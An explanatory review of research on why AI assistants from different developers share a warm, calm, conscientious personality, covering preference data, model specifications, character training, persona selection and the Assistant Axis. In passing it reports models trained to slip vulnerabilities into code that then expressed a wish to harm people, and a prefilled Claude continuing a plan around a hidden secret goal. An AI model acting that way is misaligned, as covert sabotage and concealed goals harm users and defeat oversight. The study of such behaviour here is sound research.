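The few trait scores available don't show such an effect. Han and colleagues compared base models with fully tuned ones, so they couldn't separate the stages. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) compiles published scores for 31 models, including two pairs in which one model had also gone through direct preference optimisation. On the TRAIT test, Tülu 2 7B scored 85.8 for conscientiousness before this step and 85.9 after. In the other pair, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B scored 92.0 for conscientiousness and 73.7 for agreeableness, while its preference-trained counterpart, Zephyr 7B, scored 90.9 and 67.2. Conscientiousness was already high in these models after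 supervised fine-tuning. But there are only two pairs, both from 2023, and a score of 92 leaves little room for a rise.

Pretraining seems to supply the model's idea of a trait. Persona vectors are directions in a network's internal activity that strengthen a trait when researchers add them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took these vectors from versions of Olmo 3 saved during pretraining and added them to the fine-tuned model. For one trait, vectors from versions saved in the first 1.25 trillion tokens, a fifth of pretraining, had no reliable effect, but a vector from the version saved at 2.97 trillion tokens clearly strengthened it. However, a model that can represent humour or rudeness halfway through pretraining need not show either by default, and its default could still come from later training.

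### Whether raters and reward models agree

Shared raters can explain the likeness only if different developers' raters, or the reward models used in their place, rate the same manner highly. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people rating each answer or pair of answers. The raters often disagreed about which of two answers was better. The researchers then compared six reward models and four judge models with the average human rating. The models matched that average less well when people considered answers about equally good or disagreed about them.

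Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give different scores to equally good answers, so that training overvalues one of them. This could well make one model's answers narrower. It would make different developers' models alike only if their reward models overvalued the same answer, and the study reports how reward models correlate with people rather than with each other. Correlations with people put only loose limits on the correlation between two reward models. If each correlates with people at r, their correlation with each other can be anything from 2r² − 1 to 1. With r = 0.4, the range is −0.68 to 1.

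It is plausible that open models share raters. Bhatia and colleagues note that widely used preference datasets often consist of synthetic answers scored by a ready-made reward model, so several developers may be training their models to score well on the same one. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish enough about their preference data to show whether the same is true of them. Researchers could still test the idea with a modest study, writing a patient and a playful answer to each of a few hundred questions, equally correct and equally long. They could then see whether groups of raters from different countries, and reward models from different developers, prefer the same answer.

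### An experiment that could decide

The most informative test would vary the base model, fine-tuning data and preference data separately and measure traits at every step. Researchers could take four base models from different developers and fine-tune each separately on two datasets, one written by people and one by an existing assistant. They would then train each fine-tuned model separately on three sets of preference data. The first could be a popular public set. In the second, raters would prefer the more expressive answer, and in the third, the two answers would match in tone and differ only in accuracy. This design would produce 8 fine-tuned and 24 preference-trained models. With as many trials per model as Krishna and colleagues ran, the trait-choice test would take about 328,000 trials in all.

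If pretraining is responsible, trait rankings should be similar across all four base models, regardless of the data used later. If preference training is responsible, models with different bases should have similar rankings only when they share preference data. If the fine-tuning data matter most, the rankings should depend on whether humans or assistants wrote the examples, and preference training should change them little. The accuracy-only set is the important control, because if it produces the same orderly profile as the popular set, raters' taste in tone can't be the main cause.

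Base models are hard to test this way because they can't follow the instruction to adopt one of two traits. The researchers could fine-tune each one very lightly on about a thousand examples with as little tone as possible, a set similar in size to Fortier and colleagues'. Or they could compare the probabilities that a base model assigns to two prewritten replies, one for each trait. They should also repeat the test on some of the models and use more than one judge.

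A smaller version needs no new training, since checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 from each training stage are already available. Running the trait-choice test on them would show whether "structured" comes to rank first after supervised fine-tuning or only after preference optimisation. Both suites come from one institute, so the result would be poor evidence about other developers.

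## Whether developers aim at the same character

Fine-tuning examples and preference data shape an assistant's manner, and developers choose both. If several companies chose them with the same character in mind, their assistants could turn out alike even if they shared no base model, raters or training examples. Some developers publish documents describing what they want from their assistants, so readers can check part of this explanation.

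### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. The draft of May 2024 gave the assistant three objectives: to help developers and users, benefit humanity and reflect well on the company (OpenAI, 2024). The version of October 2025 listed three principles: to maximise helpfulness and users' freedom, minimise harm and choose sensible defaults. It also described the assistant as "fundamentally a tool" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the default conversational style as warm, empathetic and helpful, and as able to change with the situation. OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The listed changes mostly concern matters other than style, such as how to handle false premises, though OpenAI also clarified how assistants should relate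 to teenagers.

Anthropic added character training to its process with Claude 3, and said in its 2024 announcement that it wanted Claude to have richer traits "like curiosity, open-mindedness, and thoughtfulness" (quoted in RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*). *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, cites the same three traits along with Anthropic's statement that it trained its Claude 4 models to be helpful, honest and harmless. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, the company also trains Claude to respond warmly.

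| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General aims | Help users and leave them free, minimise harm, choose sensible defaults | Be helpful, honest and harmless |
| Manner and traits | Warm, empathetic, helpful | Curious, open-minded, thoughtful, warm |
| Governing text | The Model Spec, which ranks instructions by authority | A "constitution" of behavioural principles |
| Checks on the result | A test suite based on the Model Spec | Researchers watch how each trait changes the model's behaviour |

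Both companies want a warm assistant, and warmth should raise agreeableness scores. Curiosity and open-mindedness should raise openness, the one high score that was poorly explained by a general tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Neither company's list of traits includes calm or diligence, although assistants also describe themselves as calm and conscientious. These two traits may come with helpfulness, since a helpful answer is usually complete and even-tempered. OpenAI's formatting guidance probably also makes answers look orderly.

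The companies differ more in how they think of the assistant. OpenAI treats it as a tool for users to reshape, and a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to override the default against swearing. Anthropic presents Claude as a character with traits of its own. This difference hardly showed on the trait-choice test, where Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were at the top of the range for similarity. It fits somewhat better with the results of the stress test on conflicting values, in which Claude models favoured ethical responsibility and OpenAI's models favoured efficiency.

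Published aims are not a record of what training achieved. OpenAI calls the Model Spec its formal framework for model behaviour, but says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the document is partly a target and that its models don't yet follow it perfectly. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents the company's tests for measuring the gap. The surveys also found much the same profile in several of the assistants from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and ByteDance, so a common target could explain the likeness only if it extended well beyond OpenAI and Anthropic.

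### The older formula

"Helpful, honest, harmless" is the closest the industry has come to a common target. Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed it in 2021, and in the company's 2022 Constitutional AI method, a model criticised its own answers using written principles. Maiya and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers of open models still aimed only at these three qualities, while the leading companies had gone on to train character.

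The formula restricts what an assistant does but not its manner. Maiya and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Where can I buy steroids?" The original Llama 3.1 8B refuses in one short sentence. A version trained to be caring gently suggests healthier approaches, a sarcastic one jokes about the user becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and a poetic one talks about rivers carving stone. None of them helps the user buy steroids, so all four are about equally harmless.

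The three small models in the study also differed in manner before any character training. Qwen 2.5 7B preferred to be methodical and formal, Llama 3.1 8B colloquial, and Gemma 3 4B excitable and enthusiastic. Gemma's highest-rated trait in one version of the test was "anxious", which does not fit easily with the calm profile in the surveys. If all three developers aimed at the same formula, it was too loose to give their models the same personality. It may still have excluded some traits, because few raters would call a rude or careless answer helpful.

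### Turning a written aim into a trait

Companies don't fully disclose their character training, so Maiya and colleagues built an open version. It starts with a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". They wrote eleven constitutions, for characters including a humorous assistant, an over-apologetic one, a loving one and a malicious one.

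A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, then answered a set of requests with the constitution in its system prompt. The student, the model being trained, answered the same requests without the constitution. Direct preference optimisation trained the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. In the last stage, the student wrote its own training data. It answered ten prompts about itself 1,000 times each (one asked for a Wikipedia-style biography) and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts was meant to teach it details of the character that the constitution left out.

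To check whether the new character had become the default, the researchers told the models to drop any role play and answer naturally. A classifier then guessed from each answer which of the eleven characters the model had. Models that got their character from a system prompt often reverted to the generic helpful assistant, and character-trained models did so less often. In a harder test, the untrained model wrote the first answer in a conversation and the trained one wrote the second. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it makes no mistakes, was 0.66 for Qwen after the teacher stage alone and 0.86 after both stages. For Llama it rose from 0.79 to 0.95.

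Training can therefore give one model any of several lasting characters, at least in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and it can also make different models alike. Training all three models on the loving constitution sharply raised their similarity on the trait-choice test. Some of that rise probably has other causes, since all three imitated one teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, which also judged which traits they chose.

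Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, worked from human examples instead of a constitution. They used 846,304 Facebook posts by people with known Big Five scores to fine-tune versions of Llama 3 8B to write like people high or low on each trait. These trait models then adjusted another model's choice of each word as it replied to 10,000 everyday situations. This produced 100,000 short dialogues, with a high and a low reply for each trait in every situation. The researchers trained Llama 3 models on these dialogues with supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimisation. The table shows the 70-billion-parameter model's scores on a 120-item IPIP-NEO test.

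| Trait | No instruction | Original model, told to be low / high | Fine-tuned model, told to be low / high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 3.6 | 1.3 / 4.6 | 1.1 / 4.9 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.0 | 1.4 / 5.0 | 1.3 / 5.0 |
| Extraversion | 3.5 | 1.6 / 5.0 | 1.3 / 5.0 |
| Agreeableness | 4.0 | 1.1 / 4.8 | 1.0 / 4.9 |
| Neuroticism | 2.3 | 1.7 / 4.9 | 1.2 / 4.9 |

Without instructions, the model had the familiar agreeable, conscientious and fairly calm profile. It could also move to either end of every scale, but an instruction worked nearly as well as training, and the trained models' prompts still named the trait and its level. *BIG5-CHAT* is therefore good evidence that a model can play any profile on a questionnaire, but it does little to show that training changed the model's default. The open character training tested the default more directly.

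If an unusual character made a model less capable, developers would have a reason to avoid one. Maiya and colleagues found little sign of this when they trained a loving character. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.4% on a general knowledge test before character training and 65.3% after, with a standard error of about 3.4 points. The malicious character scored 53.9%, but its constitution included instructions to mislead people. The researchers did not run these tests on the sarcastic or impulsive characters.

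Li and colleagues found that reasoning scores differed with the personality a model was given. Averaged over their tests, the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model scored 60.9 when told to be conscientious and 56.9 when told not to be. It scored 61.2 with low neuroticism and 58.7 with high. After preference training, the gap for neuroticism was far larger (57.5 against 36.9), while the disagreeable model scored slightly higher than the agreeable one (51.3 against 49.7). A developer who kept whichever version did best on such tests would tend to end up with a calm and conscientious assistant without having thought about personality. This is speculative, since a model told to play a careless person may give careless answers as part of the role.

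### Grok as a test case

xAI has promoted Grok since its launch in 2023 as wittier and less restrained than other assistants. If character follows from the developer's aim, Grok should stand out.

It does so in some respects, such as its compliance in the stress test and its extraversion in the therapy sessions, but it still showed the core of the shared profile in those sessions and on the trait-choice test.

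xAI may have cared about humour and permissiveness and left everything else to its data and raters. Alternatively, it may have wanted a more unusual character and only partly achieved it through training. The tests used different versions of Grok and can't distinguish between these explanations. They do suggest that a developer can deliberately make a model different in a few traits and still see ordinary scores on the rest.

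### Learning from other assistants

Assistants can also become alike unintentionally, if one learns from another's output. Developers sometimes train a model on another model's answers deliberately, which is called distillation. Maiya and colleagues' experiment is a small demonstration, in which models from Meta, Alibaba and Google were all taught a new manner using output from GLM 4.5 Air. A developer who used a rival's answers only as examples of good coding or clear explanation would probably import their tone as well. The data for Olmo 3 show that developers do use other models' answers in this way.

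Maiya and colleagues also cite research in which one model's persona passed to another through text that seemed unrelated to it. Both models came from the same pretraining checkpoint. Companies that pretrain their own models don't share a checkpoint, so any traits their models pick up from one another more likely spread through text that visibly shows those traits.

A developer can copy another assistant's character by accident, because recent pretraining text already contains chatbot output. That text also includes many descriptions of assistants, which can shape behaviour even without examples to copy. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German,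 though its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. In the same way, thousands of articles calling ChatGPT polite and tireless could influence the next company's model, which also identifies as an AI assistant. No one has measured how large this effect is for personality.

### A common stock of characters

Marks and colleagues use this experiment in a more general argument. If it is right, assistants would be alike even if no model had been trained on another's output. To predict text well, a network must model the people in it, including their goals, moods and ways of speaking. Pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate a large range of characters. Later training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. Before companies fine-tuned assistants, Askell and colleagues got a base model to act as one by prompting it with fourteen example conversations, which suggests that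 the model could already simulate something like this character.

By the same argument, Marks and colleagues hold that rewarding a model for a certain answer makes it more like the sort of character who would give that answer, in other situations as well. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people, since someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely than average to be malicious. The same training did not have this effect when the user's prompt openly asked for insecure code, because the model was then only following instructions.

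Marks and colleagues do not discuss questionnaires here, but their argument can be applied to the shared profile. Raters reward complete, accurate and patient answers. The people in books and on websites who give such answers tend to be organised, kind and calm, so a model rewarded for similar answers would describe itself that way even if nobody trained it on a personality item. Developers who train on overlapping text and have similar ideas of a good answer would arrive at similar characters. This would also explain the traits missing from the published lists, and why scores on most of the traits rise and fall together.

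Marks and colleagues support their view with examples of odd model behaviour. Claude refers to "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, which makes sense if the Assistant draws on human characters. When they started an answer for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. They think later training is very unlikely to have rewarded such a goal.

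These examples show that assistants draw on pretraining, but not how much of a given assistant comes from it. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they ask whether models will stay as persona-like as reinforcement learning grows. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *The persona selection model* considered this question especially important, and pointed to a scenario in which reinforcement learning uses more computing power than pretraining. Developers can also still choose among the personas learned in pretraining, which include both a patient expert and a sarcastic one, and the open character training could bring out either.

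### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from inside three open models, Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. While a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and measure how the point moves when the model plays a different character.

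With help from Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers first drew up 275 roles, from consultant and teenager to ghost and leviathan. Each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions for every role, or 1,200 answers per role, and gave another 1,200 as itself. A judge model removed answers that didn't show the role, and the researchers averaged the activations in a middle layer over the rest. This gave between 377 and 463 points per model, since a role could have one point for full role play and another for answers in which the model still called itself an AI. The researchers then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the points were most spread out.

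In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant lay near the professional end, 3% of the range from the edge. In the other leading directions, it was 27% to 50% from the nearest edge. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average for all fully played roles. It pointed roughly the same way as the main direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer.

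The axis also affects behaviour. When the researchers pushed activations away from the Assistant end, the models took on other identities more readily. Qwen, told to be an economist and asked where it came from, normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but when pushed it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Pushing towards the Assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character. Without any pushing, all three models mostly stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted from it in conversations about emotional troubles or AI consciousness, a change that a short questionnaire would miss.

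### How far the axis is shared

One can't compare activations between models directly, because each network has its own internal coordinates. Lu and colleagues instead measured how strongly each role pointed along each model's main direction, then correlated these scores between models. Every pair of models correlated above 0.92. The correlations were weaker for the next two directions. For the second, Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.89, but Gemma correlated at less than 0.61 with either. For the third, Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.56, and Gemma was almost unrelated to both.

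A correlation of 0.92 means that the models rank characters similarly by how much they resemble an assistant, but it does not prove that they have the same assistant. Two people could rank the same 275 characters from most to least like a librarian and still be very different librarians. The Assistant's position in the other directions allows for such differences, because a point 30% from the nearest edge could lie near either side. The roles also capture only part of what happens inside the models, since the components of the role space explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat answers.

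Lu and colleagues found that the models' Assistants resembled different traits. The table lists these alongside the traits that stood out when Maiya and colleagues gave a trait-choice test to smaller models of the same families.

| Family | Traits closest to the default, in Lu and colleagues | Preferred traits before character training, in Maiya and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | Calm, methodical (Gemma 2 27B) | Excitable, enthusiastic, anxious (Gemma 3 4B) |
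| Qwen | Pensive, educational, meticulous (Qwen 3 32B) | Methodical, formal (Qwen 2.5 7B) |
| Llama | Strategic, patient, diplomatic (Llama 3.3 70B) | Colloquial (Llama 3.1 8B) |

The two Gemma models have nearly opposite personalities, while the Qwen models are fairly consistent with one another. The methods, sizes and generations all differ, so any of them could explain the contrast. There is at least no sign here that Google had settled on one personality for Gemma.

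Researchers could settle what the axis measures without training new models by computing the main direction for the sarcastic, loving and over-apologetic versions of Llama 3.1 8B that Maiya and colleagues released. If the roles line up the same way in all three, we can infer little about an assistant's traits from the shared direction.

### What untuned models already contain

In one of two experiments on base models, Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the role-played answers of the tuned version and repeated the analysis. The first three directions closely matched those of the tuned model, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. Pretraining had therefore already taught the model to tell these characters apart. However, the base model was only reading these answers, so the experiment doesn't show which character it would adopt on its own.

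In the other, more informative experiment, the researchers took the Assistant Axis from tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it at various strengths to the activations of the base versions. They had the base models complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" 400 times at each strength. When pushed towards the Assistant end of the axis, both models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and much less often about religious or spiritual purposes. Both also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that the tuned Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters already present in the base model, and later acquires other features, such as being an AI.

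This supports the persona selection argument for agreeableness, but less clearly for the rest of the profile. Words for neuroticism, such as "anxious" and "impatient", became rarer only in Gemma. In Llama, words for openness, such as "curious" and "creative", became rarer, although the surveyed assistants score high on openness. If that result is typical, their curiosity comes from something other than the stock of helpful professionals, possibly later training of the kind Anthropic describes.

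Both base models date from 2024, so the helpful character in them could come partly from earlier assistants instead of human coaches and consultants. Repeating the experiment on a base model whose pretraining text ends before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, would separate these two sources.
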